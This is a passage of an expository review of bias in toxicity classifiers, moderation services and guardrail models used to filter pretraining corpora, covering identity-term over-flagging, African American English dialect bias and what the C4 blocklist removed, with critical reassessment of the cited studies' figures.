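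Templates are short and artificial, so Borkan and colleagues also published 1.8 million real comments that crowd workers had rated for toxicity. For about 450,000 of them, the workers also marked which identities the comment mentioned. One version of Detoxify was later trained on this "unintended bias" dataset. Of all the comments, 8.0% are toxic, but the share is 28.4% for comments that mention homosexuality, 21.3% for transgender people, 15.0% for men and 13.7% for women. It is also 22.8% for comments that mention heterosexuality, which suggests that the figures reflect heated arguments about sexuality as well as hostility to minorities. Jigsaw built the dataset to expose bias, but a classifier trained on it without a correction learns from the same imbalance that caused the bias.

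On these real comments, both versions of Perspective showed more bias than on the templates. The bias was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people and weakest for comments about men, Christians and Asians. The sixth version improved on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of its new examples, but much less across comments of all lengths. A scorer can therefore do well on a template test and still misjudge longer text, which makes up most of a pretraining corpus.

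In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2020) trained several kinds of classifier on the same dataset. All the usable ones had a false-positive rate two to three times as high for comments that mention an identity as for other comments (for example, 3% against 1%). One of them was a network that processes a comment word by word in both directions, so sensitivity to word order did not eliminate the gap. Some of the gap may arise because arguments about identity probably include more borderline comments, which human raters also find hard to judge.

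### Identity terms in newer scorers

The bias persists in commercial products. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw during 2024. They replaced the name of a minority in each sentence with that of the corresponding majority and compared the scores. The names of most minorities raised the score. Terms for LGBTQIA+ people did so in every service and every set of sentences. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold. Terms for Latinos mostly scored slightly lower than "white".

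One source was HateXplain, a research collection of social media posts. Of its posts that contained one of the study's neutral identity terms, 85% were labeled "hate speech". A classifier trained on such data would have few examples of harmless uses of those terms.

Hartmann and colleagues also read about 900 false positives to find out what had triggered each one. Some were neutral sentences in which only the identity term raised the score. These made up 27% of the sample for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective. Perspective's figure is the most relevant here because developers have used Perspective to score pretraining text. However, it is a share of Perspective's false positives and doesn't show how many there were. Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts in one test set and 42% in another.

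Perspective's remaining bias also appears when it scores text written by language models. Welbl and colleagues found that the word "gay" was far more common in flagged samples than in the rest.

Guardrails and other newer services can associate a group with a particular kind of harm. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) found that five moderation services, four of them aimed at generative AI, wrongly flagged text about identities more often than other text. The services tended to flag text about disability under self-harm or health, and text about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful. Widening a scorer's definition of harm beyond toxicity can therefore create new associations like these.

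A group's own slang can also raise a text's score. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann et al., 2025) collected 3,405 sentences containing queer slang that annotators had judged harmless. Hate-speech detectors gave higher toxicity scores to the slang of African American and Latino queer communities than to other queer slang. Because all the sentences were harmless, differences in hateful content cannot explain the gap.

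### Seven filters on Common Crawl

These tests all use comments, posts or artificial sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier instead ran seven filters on web pages from Common Crawl. They drew five samples of about 103,000 English documents each, used software to find people's names in them, and looked the names up in Wikidata, a public database, to get the people's gender and origin. Each sample contained on average about 128,000 mentions of identifiable people. The origin category "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

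Five of the filters target harmful text: the Shutterstock word list used for C4, a list of slurs derived from the Hatebase database, Perspective with a threshold of 0.8, Dolma's fastText classifier, and the profanity checker from The Pile. The other two filter for quality by comparing a page with Wikipedia or with pages that Reddit users had recommended. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

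| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| fastText (Dolma) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity checker | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality: like Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality: like Reddit links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

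The C4 list removed mentions of Western women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of Western men, and fastText removed them at three times the rate. But Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that the harm filters always remove women at a higher rate than men is too strong. Perspective's rates for Western women and men differ by only 0.02 percentage points, or about four of the sample's 22,000 mentions of Western women, and its rates for post-colonial women and men are the same. The Hatebase list removed a larger share of the mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. There is no consistent pattern by origin either, since the C4 list removed post-colonial people at a lower rate than Western people.

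Even the clearest gap changes the corpus only slightly. By these figures, women account for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after the C4 list is applied. The quality filters, which were not designed to address harm, have a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The filter based on Reddit links raises women's share to 24.7%. A developer who ran both kinds of filter could therefore end up with a larger share of mentions of women than the raw web had. The benchmark does understate the effect of the C4 list in one respect, because it removed single sentences, whereas C4's developers discarded the whole page and every mention on it.

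The benchmark measures flag rates, not error rates, because nobody labelled the removed sentences. Developers would probably want some of the removals. Among the Western women in sentences that the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which is not among the five most common occupations of Western women in the samples. The C4 list's most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude". They also included "dick", which is also a man's first name and may have inflated the figures for men. One of the Hatebase list's most frequent matches was "married to", a phrase found in many harmless biographies.

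The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, the profanity checker 2,155 and fastText 2,649. The profanity checker flagged 90% of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 36% of those that fastText flagged. The choice of scorer therefore affects which people are left out of a corpus, as well as how many.

### The June 2026 audit

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, published in June 2026 by Stranisci, Hardmeier and three other researchers, goes beyond named people. It searches the same Common Crawl snapshot for sentences that mention gender or a place of origin, using names, gender words and words for nationalities. It runs four filters and three guardrail models on these sentences. Three of the filters, the two word lists and Dolma's classifier, come from the earlier benchmark. The fourth is HateBERT, a language model retrained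 on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge. The audit counts Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe.

The audit divides its sentences into 72,659 that at least one filter flagged and 257,210 from the same documents that no filter flagged. Across both sets, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (κ = 0.60), while Llama Guard agreed with them much less (0.34 and 0.30). Among the filters, only the C4 word list, a list of forbidden words from a stock-photo company, agreed noticeably with the guardrails (κ = 0.50 with Qwen3Guard, 0.50 with MD-Judge and 0.25 with Llama Guard). It agreed with them more than two trained classifiers did, probably because the list and the guardrails all react to sexual content, while the other filters mainly target insults and hate.

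Among the sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail still labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. Two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe labels on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters is designed to detect.

The audit's main claim is that these systems flag sentences about marginalised groups more often than sentences about other groups. The table shows the percentage of sentences about each group that each system flagged.

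| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Western Europe | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase word list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 | 0.2 |
| C4 word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 29.0 | 8.1 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 6.5 | 95.9 |
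| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 37.9 | 98.7 |

The audit concludes that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups, but its figures do not support this for the filters. Among the filters, only the C4 list flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. The Hatebase list and Dolma's classifier flagged them slightly less often, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. The three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people and of women much more often.

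### How far the audit's group rates can be trusted

These percentages do not describe ordinary web text because, according to the audit's account of its method, they come from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The C4 list flags almost half of the cisgender mentions here, whereas it removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions in the earlier benchmark.

Selecting sentences in this way can create a gap between groups that the filter treats alike. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the C4 list flags ten about each. If the other filters flag ten more about the first group and two more about the second, the flagged set contains 20 sentences about the first group and 12 about the second. The C4 list's rate is then 50% for the first group and 83% for the second, although it flagged 1% of the sentences about each. Something similar could explain the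 figures for transgender people. The Hatebase list contains no slurs aimed at them, so it adds fewer sentences about them to the flagged set, and the C4 list accounts for a larger share of those that are flagged.

The selection also affects the guardrails' flag rates. If more of one group's sentences enter the set because of a sexual word, the guardrails will label more of them unsafe, whether or not they react to the group's name. The regional figures fit this explanation, since the guardrails tend to flag more sentences in regions where the C4 list finds more sexual vocabulary. Across the ten regions in the audit, the list's flag rate has a correlation of 0.93 with Qwen3Guard's, 0.92 with Llama Guard's and 0.73 with MD-Judge's. Group rates for the 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged would help to separate the effect of selection from a reaction to group names, but for those sentences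 the audit reports only the kinds of harm that the guardrails assigned.

It is also unclear which sentences the rates cover. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for a group would add up to at least 100%. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77%, so either the sample included some unflagged sentences or some of the figures are wrong. The sizes of the two sets also add up to 329,869, but the audit gives 308,308 for the combined set.

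The most striking result is that Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of Central American mentions, against 26.2% for other regions. The sample was probably not tiny. The audit gives no count for each region beyond a minimum of 50, but rates of 0.2% and 0.4% are possible only with about 445 sentences or more. However, the C4 list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, which means that almost all of them contained a word from a mostly sexual list. Ordinary text about Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations' classification, would not contain such words so often. The sentences may come largely from pornographic pages or sexual advertisements, perhaps many copies of a few templates. The audit's confidence intervals for group rates would not reveal such repetition, because they treat each sentence as independent. The result is therefore poor evidence that guardrails penalise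 Central Americans, although it is good evidence that they flag sexual text.

The finding about women is better supported. The earlier benchmark started from all mentions of named people, flagged or not, and also found that the C4 list removed a larger share of the mentions of women than of men. The finding about transgender people has not been checked this way on web text. It is plausible, because LGBTQIA+ terms strongly raised the scores from commercial services when Hartmann and colleagues changed nothing else in the sentence. But the audit can't show how large the gap is in a normal corpus, or how much of it comes from the group's name.

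### What the annotators would have kept

For the audit, two linguistics students also judged whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. If their judgments are taken at face value, only about one flag in ten was right.

That figure would be too pessimistic for filtering as a whole. The audit oversampled sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed, and a flag on a disputed sentence is more likely to be a mistake than a flag on which every system agrees. The two students who judged the sentences came from one university course, do not represent readers in general, and agreed with each other only moderately. The question also favoured keeping text. The students weighed the harm of removing a sentence against the harm of leaving it in, so they could find a sentence unpleasant and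 still want a model to learn from it.

Their reasons show how difficult some of the decisions were. They marked 41 sentences for removal because they presented sex workers as goods for sale, but wanted to keep 22 similar ones because removing them would make sex workers invisible. They would have kept 37 sentences because the text represented a group, 54 because it expressed a political view and 76 because it gave practical information.

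The audit does not break the verdicts down by group, so they cannot show whether the systems are biased against any group. They do confirm that some of the removed text is plainly harmless. For example, the systems flagged one sentence, from a description of fictional characters, that the students would have kept. It calls one character a "baby dyke" and compares another, an African American drag queen, to the activist Sylvia Rivera.

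## Bias against text written in a dialect

A scorer can penalise a group's writing even when the text doesn't name the group. If it gives high harmfulness scores to the words and grammar that members of the group use, its errors affect their writing on any subject. For example, it can score a report of a sports match as toxic because of the dialect the author writes in.

The best-studied case is African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans and some other people speak. Its grammar follows regular rules that differ from those of mainstream American English. Speakers can leave out "is" ("She at the library studying"), use "be" for habitual actions ("He be driving") and mark a negative twice ("I ain't bothering nobody"), none of which makes a sentence rude.

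AAE also has vocabulary that outsiders misread. In "I saw his ass yesterday", the words "his ass" mean "him". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave that sentence a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". The two sentences differ by a swear word, though, so these scores don't show whether Perspective also reacts to AAE grammar.

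### From raters to labels to classifier

The error starts with the people who label the training data. A rater who doesn't speak AAE sees a tweet without knowing who wrote it, mistakes a friendly phrase for an insult and marks the tweet as offensive. A classifier trained on many such labels learns to treat AAE vocabulary as evidence of offence. The same thing can happen to any scorer trained on human judgements, including a reward model.

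Sap and colleagues looked for each step in two collections of tweets that hate-speech researchers often use for training. The smaller has about 25,000 tweets, collected by searching for terms from the Hatebase slur database. The larger has about 100,000. Neither records the author's dialect, so the team estimated it with a detector that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built in 2016. Those researchers matched about 60 million geotagged American tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from, then trained a model on which words go with which population. The detector estimates how much of the language in a new text is typical of Black, white, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods. Most of the findings below depend on these estimates.

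In both collections, tweets that more closely resembled African American English (AAE) were more likely to have been labeled offensive or abusive by raters. The correlation was 0.42 for the offensive label in the smaller collection and 0.35 for the abusive label in the larger one.

Collecting tweets by searching for slurs adds to the bias. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) points out that AAE is over-represented in the smaller collection because some of the Hatebase terms that occur most often on Twitter are common in AAE. Raters labelled 77% of that collection offensive. Better raters alone would not fix this, because a collection that selects AAE tweets for their slurs will contain few ordinary AAE tweets.

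Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The classifier trained on the smaller collection labelled as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that raters had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. With the larger collection, the shares wrongly labelled abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%. The true error rates for AAE are probably higher, because flagging a harmless tweet counts as correct here if the raters also misread it.

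Yet the first classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%). These figures imply that raters labelled at least 87% of the AAE tweets offensive, so a classifier that labels nearly all of them offensive will usually agree with the raters.

### Telling raters the dialect

The correlation between AAE and "offensive" labels could also arise if the AAE tweets in these collections were ruder. To test whether raters' ignorance of the dialect contributes, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of online workers saw only the tweet. Another also saw the detector's estimate of its dialect, and a third was prompted to think about the author's likely race. Each tweet got five ratings per condition.

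When raters saw an AAE tweet alone, they said it could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. That share fell to 33.1% when they knew the dialect and to 30.1% when they considered race. The share of answers saying the tweet offended the rater personally fell from 26.9% to 23.2% when raters knew the dialect and to 18.0% when they considered race. For this question, only the drop in the race condition was statistically significant.

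This experiment is the best evidence for the first step, because every group rated the same tweets. Even where the detector was wrong and raters received false information about a tweet, the change in their ratings shows that beliefs about dialect affect the label. The experiment doesn't show which labels are correct. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. Some of the tweets, chosen partly from a collection of slurs, are no doubt offensive in any dialect. Still, the drop is large enough to explain why other researchers have tried correcting training labels to account for dialect.

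### Raters' own attitudes

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of hostility to a dialect's speakers, which is different from ignorance of the dialect, in two studies. In one, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, including five in African American English (AAE) that were free of swearing. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE that could contain swear words or slurs.

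The researchers expected white raters to find AAE more toxic than Black raters did, but race made no significant difference in either study. In the first, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call the AAE posts racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No attitude was significantly related to how offensive raters found those posts. Raters who scored higher on the same scale tended to find anti-Black posts less offensive, with a much stronger correlation of −0.51.

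The second study found a somewhat larger effect. Conservative raters gave AAE posts higher scores for offensiveness and racism, and the difference was largest for posts with a reclaimed form of the n-word. The paper's abstract describes strong associations between raters' beliefs and their ratings, which is fair for anti-Black posts but too strong for AAE. The first study may understate the effect because its five AAE posts were clean and gave raters little to misread. Even so, neither study gives developers reason to think that screening out prejudiced raters or hiring more Black raters would remove most of the bias.

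A small comparison in *Annotators with Attitudes* also suggests that Perspective's scores for AAE posts follow white raters' judgements of racism slightly more closely than Black raters' (a difference in correlation of 0.08, p = 0.07). The researchers call the comparison a pilot.

### How much of the bias is vocabulary

Davidson and colleagues trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections of tweets. They ran each classifier on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language the detector rated at least 80% Black-aligned on average, and on 14.5 million by users with white-aligned language. In nine of eleven categories of abuse and spam, the classifiers flagged the AAE tweets more often.

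They then compared only tweets that contained the same word, either the reclaimed form of the n-word or "bitch". The table shows the percentage of tweets that received each label, with AAE first and white-aligned English second.

| Training tweets and label | All tweets | With the reclaimed n-word | With "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection, "hate speech" | 4.9 / 1.9 | 57.8 / 64.5 | 1.7 / 1.5 |
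| Smaller collection, "offensive" | 17.3 / 6.5 | 41.8 / 34.7 | 98.8 / 99.1 |
| Larger collection, "hateful" | 11.1 / 6.1 | 91.2 / 93.0 | 7.4 / 2.7 |
| Larger collection, "abusive" | 17.8 / 8.0 | 8.6 / 6.7 | 92.5 / 96.8 |
| Keyword collection, "harassment" | 3.2 / 2.3 | 8.5 / 7.8 | 9.9 / 9.1 |
| Activist-labelled collection, "sexism" | 2.3 / 1.2 | 4.0 / 2.6 | 34.9 / 29.0 |

When tweets containing the same word are compared, most of the gaps between dialects shrink and some reverse. The classifiers trained on the smaller and larger collections gave nearly every tweet containing the reclaimed n-word or "bitch" one of their two harmful labels, whatever the dialect. A pretraining filter that deleted both categories would therefore delete nearly all such tweets. AAE speakers would lose more text because they use the words more. The reclaimed n-word appears in about 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15%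 of the others, and "bitch" appears in 1.7% and 0.5%.

But these two words explain at most about a quarter of the difference. The classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 22.2% of AAE tweets and 8.4% of white-aligned tweets under one label or the other, a gap of 13.8 points. The two words occur in at most 3.95% of the AAE tweets and at least 0.5% of the white-aligned tweets, so they can account for no more than about 3.5 points. Other swear words and harmless features of AAE could account for the rest. So could a real difference in abuse, which Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out, since nobody labelled these tweets. Subject matter may also contribute, since Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, found that some topics in the larger collection were both associated with AAE and disproportionately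 labelled abusive.

These classifiers were all trained on tweets, but *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, which was trained on the same Jigsaw comments as Dolma's toxicity classifiers. Toxic-bert's average toxicity score was 0.28 for 10,000 AAE tweets and 0.15 for 10,000 white-aligned tweets. The median AAE tweet scored about 0.05, so a minority of high scores accounts for most of the difference. Ghimire assumes that every tweet was harmless, so the paper's "false-positive rates" are the shares of all tweets that toxic-bert flagged.

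### AAE in pretraining corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in pretraining text instead of tweets. They ran Blodgett's detector on 12 mainly English corpora and counted the documents for which AAE was the most likely of the four categories.

| Corpus | Documents classified as AAE |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
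| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 0.11% |
| The Pile | 0.08% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| Olmo-mix (sample) | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The sampled figures are rough. For RedPajama-v2 and Olmo-mix, the published document counts imply higher shares, of 0.39% and 0.13%.

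Harm scoring probably explains little of this spread. Dolma is near the top even though its developers ran two toxicity classifiers over its web pages, while FineWeb-Edu, at the bottom, keeps only text that a classifier rates as educational. C4 allows a cleaner comparison because its two versions differ only in whether the blocklist was applied. By the published counts, the blocklist removed about 166,000 of 447,000 AAE documents, or 37%, but only about 8% of all documents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* had already found that the list removes AAE disproportionately. The list also changes which AAE remains. The omitted "is", the feature detected most often before filtering, is much rarer in the filtered corpus.

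### What native speakers found

Deas and colleagues then checked the detector by having three native speakers of AAE, all with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics, judge about 1,000 of the selected C4 documents. The speakers found AAE features in 44.7% of the documents to which the detector gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 90% or more, whereas a working detector would show the opposite trend.

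Many of the wrongly selected documents were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which contain words that the detector associates with Black neighbourhoods. One was in Hawaiian Creole. The detector can also misclassify tweets. Ghimire's sample of AAE includes a tweet that consists only of "Smh", a widespread internet abbreviation for "shaking my head", which the detector gave a 90% probability of being AAE.

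The annotators judged that 51% of the texts with features of African American English (AAE) in the filtered C4 were probably not written by AAE speakers. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from corporate accounts imitating the dialect. The annotators also judged 28.9% of the AAE in the filtered C4 inappropriate for a model to generate and 24.5% stereotyping, but these two figures deserve little weight because agreement between annotators was slight on the first (κ = 0.19) and no better than chance on the second (κ = −0.02).

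These errors cast the most doubt on the corpus shares. The annotators' verdicts, weighted by the number of documents at each level of probability, suggest that about 42% of the documents above 50% probability contain AAE. If the same proportion held for all the documents counted as AAE, C4's share would fall from 0.07% to 0.03%. But only 60,000 of the 281,000 documents that Deas and colleagues counted reach 50%, and the annotators judged none of the rest. The detector also misses AAE inside documents that are mostly in mainstream English. AAE is almost certainly rare in these corpora, but the exact shares and the ranking are uncertain.

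The blocklist result is more reliable. Annotators found AAE more often in the documents that the list removed than in those it kept, so the detector's mistakes are unlikely to have created the gap. Some of the removed text may have been rap lyrics rather than everyday writing. Nearly 15% of the AAE documents in the unfiltered C4, and 12% of those in the filtered version, share a run of eight tokens with published rap lyrics.

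Blodgett and colleagues built the detector for tweets, so here it is at least used on the right kind of text, and random mistakes would make a gap look smaller than it is. Circularity is a greater danger. If the detector treats swear words as signs of AAE, the tweets it labels as AAE will be full of them, and any toxicity classifier will flag those tweets. Sap and colleagues address this problem best, because they also tested tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey, which requires no detector. In tweets sorted by the detector, their first classifier gave AAE an average "offensive" probability of 38.7%, against 18.5% for white-aligned English. In the survey tweets, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. The gap remains but is smaller, as one would expect when many African Americans tweet in mainstream English.

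### Sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 filters on documents from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection of web pages. They compared documents that the detector rated at least 80% AAE with an equal number that it rated at least 80% white-aligned. Thirteen of the filters gave the AAE documents lower scores, which made those documents more likely to be removed.

Only one of these filters, Dolma's fastText classifier, scores toxicity. Fourteen others rate quality, for example by a document's resemblance to Wikipedia or its educational value, and one identifies English. The toxicity and language filters were both among the thirteen. The test therefore gives only one result for a harm scorer, a difference in average normalised scores. This shows the direction of the bias but not how many more AAE documents a developer would lose at a given threshold.

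The choice of documents weakens the result further. In C4, the native speakers found AAE features in only about 30% of the documents that the detector rated at 80% or more. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most documents in the "AAE" group are not in AAE. A list of search terms deserves a low quality score in any dialect, so some of the quality filters' apparent bias may come from correctly rejecting junk. These documents could raise or lower the toxicity filter's apparent bias, since a list of names is seldom toxic but a page of lyrics often scores as if it were. The AAE documents were also about a third shorter.

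Another test compared AAE from three sources: transcripts of natural speech, tweets and rap lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters favoured the transcripts over the other two, and twelve favoured tweets over lyrics. The transcripts come from a linguistic corpus of African American speakers, so the doubts about the detector don't apply to them. The test shows that the source of a text affects its score even within AAE, but it can't show a penalty for dialect because Deas and colleagues had no matching transcripts in mainstream English.

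### Dolma's comparison between countries

Soldaini and colleagues tested the toxicity classifier they developed for Dolma and concluded that it had little or no dialect bias. They collected Reddit comments from forums devoted to particular countries, kept the forums with more than 50,000 comments, and calculated the share of each country's comments that the classifier marked as toxic. The share differed by less than 5 percentage points between any two countries at any threshold.

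The test covers only national varieties of English, and does so indirectly. It relies on the assumptions that most people who comment in a country's forum live there and write its variety, and that the forums are equally toxic. The developers call it a crude proxy. It leaves out AAE and other varieties within a country, because an American forum pools all its commenters. The classifier could penalise AAE heavily and still produce an ordinary average for such a forum. The result therefore doesn't contradict the one from Deas and colleagues, even though both concern Dolma's toxicity filtering.

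A limit of five percentage points is also generous. Eight of the eleven gaps that Davidson and colleagues measured are smaller than that, including the hate speech gap of 4.9% versus 1.9%. A classifier that flags 4% of comments in one forum and 8% in another would pass the test, even though it flags comments in the second forum twice as often. The audit is good evidence against very large differences between countries but weak evidence about smaller ones.

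The developers separately tested their language filter on spoken and written English from nine countries, so this test also concerned national varieties. At their threshold, the filter recognised every document as English. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which widely used language identifiers misclassified AAE as non-English more often than other English, so a language filter can remove AAE text before any harm scorer runs.

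### Other languages

There is also evidence of the problem beyond English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems, ranging from a word list to two current multilingual guardrail models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones that resemble them. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. Two of the three authors work for a company, Tuteliq, but the test sentences are public.

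They attribute both wrong flags and missed harm to systems that judge the form of a message instead of its purpose. They cite an earlier English test whose results fit the mechanism behind AAE bias. In that test, four models, two of them commercial services, correctly classified almost all harmless swearing but only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs. As with identity terms, harmless uses of these slurs are probably rare in the training data.

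Sabadin and colleagues also found that the language a classifier handles worst can appear to be the most fairly treated if an auditor reports only false positives. A classifier that recognises almost nothing in a language will rarely flag harmless text, but it will also miss abuse. Raising the threshold to avoid flagging harmless AAE text would likewise let through more abuse written in AAE.

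## Blocked topics and missed harms

A harm scorer that relies on vocabulary wrongly flags harmless text that contains alarming words and misses harmful text that contains none. Identity terms, dialect words and the ordinary vocabulary of subjects such as sex, disease and war can all cause it to flag harmless text.

| | Contains alarming words | Contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | A threat full of swear words: flagged | A calm case for expelling a minority: missed |
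| Harmless text | A leaflet for rape survivors: wrongly flagged | A recipe: passed |

A blocklist's recall is the share of harmful documents that contain a listed word, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that do. If those shares are 60% and 3%, the list misses 40% of harmful documents. Adding words may catch some of these but can't lower the false-positive rate, and removing words can't raise recall.

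Even at an overall rate as low as 3%, a filter can remove almost every page on one subject, such as contraception. A trained classifier can do better than a word list, but only to the extent that it has learned to use the context in which words appear.

### Using harmful language and discussing it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Shouting a slur at a neighbour uses it, while writing a dictionary entry on it mentions it. Filtering needs a broader version of this distinction. A text uses harmful language if it insults, threatens, incites or gives instructions for doing harm, and it discusses harm if it reports, explains, depicts or condemns such things. Both kinds of text can contain the same words.

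Sex education and medical text are easier to classify correctly than survivor testimony. A harmless page about contraception contains the word "sex" because that is its subject. Survivors often describe assaults in detail and repeat what the attacker said, including threats. The account as a whole discusses violence, but a classifier that scores one sentence at a time may score a quoted threat without that context. A filter that deletes single sentences would then remove the threat and keep the rest of the account.

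A research paper on hate speech that quotes a slur to analyse it mentions the slur without using it. The dataset behind the paper, however, may contain thousands of posts that do use hateful language, and a language model would learn from those posts even though researchers collected them for a good purpose. A developer could reasonably keep the paper and remove the dataset.

In fiction, a character can make a threat without the novelist threatening anyone, though some novelists do promote hatred through their plots. Old books often contain views, stated in the author's own voice, that most readers now consider racist. Those passages use harmful language rather than discuss it, so the reason for keeping them is their historical value.

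Political argument is the hardest case, because people on opposing sides disagree about what counts as harm. One reader may see criticism of immigration policy where another sees incitement against immigrants. Whoever controls the filter decides what counts, and may do so in bad faith. Ball and Hackemann (2026) warn in *Position* that methods for cleaning pretraining data also work for censorship. They cite a press report that Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" text and build keyword lists for offences such as "inciting the subversion of state power". In their view, keyword filters are enough to remove particular facts or events, while filters based on a trained model can remove whole viewpoints. They rely on others' reporting and take no measurements of their own, but the technical point is sound because a filter works the same way whatever its owner chooses to remove.

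### What the C4 blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* measured how much text the Shutterstock blocklist removed from C4. The list cut the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, a loss of under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. By these counts, the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. This difference is expected, because a single listed word is enough to delete a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

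The audit then used an algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or consisted of legal and political documents. If the sample is typical of all 30 million removed documents, about 21 million were in clusters that were not largely sexual.

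The clusters show only what the pages are about, and nobody judged the pages one by one, so the other 69% is not the list's error rate. Some pages in the medical or political clusters may be abusive, and some in the sexual clusters may be sex education.

The auditors read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex relationships and marriage. Most pages in this small sample were the kind the list was meant to catch. The audit recommends against using blocklists on web text at all.

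### Topical and toxic pages

For each of five kinds of harm, Mendu and colleagues label text "topical" if it discusses the harm and "toxic" if it is itself harmful. The table gives examples of both labels, and the precision and recall of their classifier, HarmFormer, for each kind of harm.

| Harm | Topical | Toxic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots and protests | Endorsement of terrorism | 0.59 | 0.44 |
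| Ideological harm | An article on why some people think the Earth is flat | Health disinformation | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | Clinical advice on sexual health | Graphic sexual exploitation | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Illegal activities | An introduction to ethical hacking | A detailed guide to financial fraud | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Self-inflicted harm | A recovery programme for addiction | Text that romanticises suicide | 0.88 | 0.88 |

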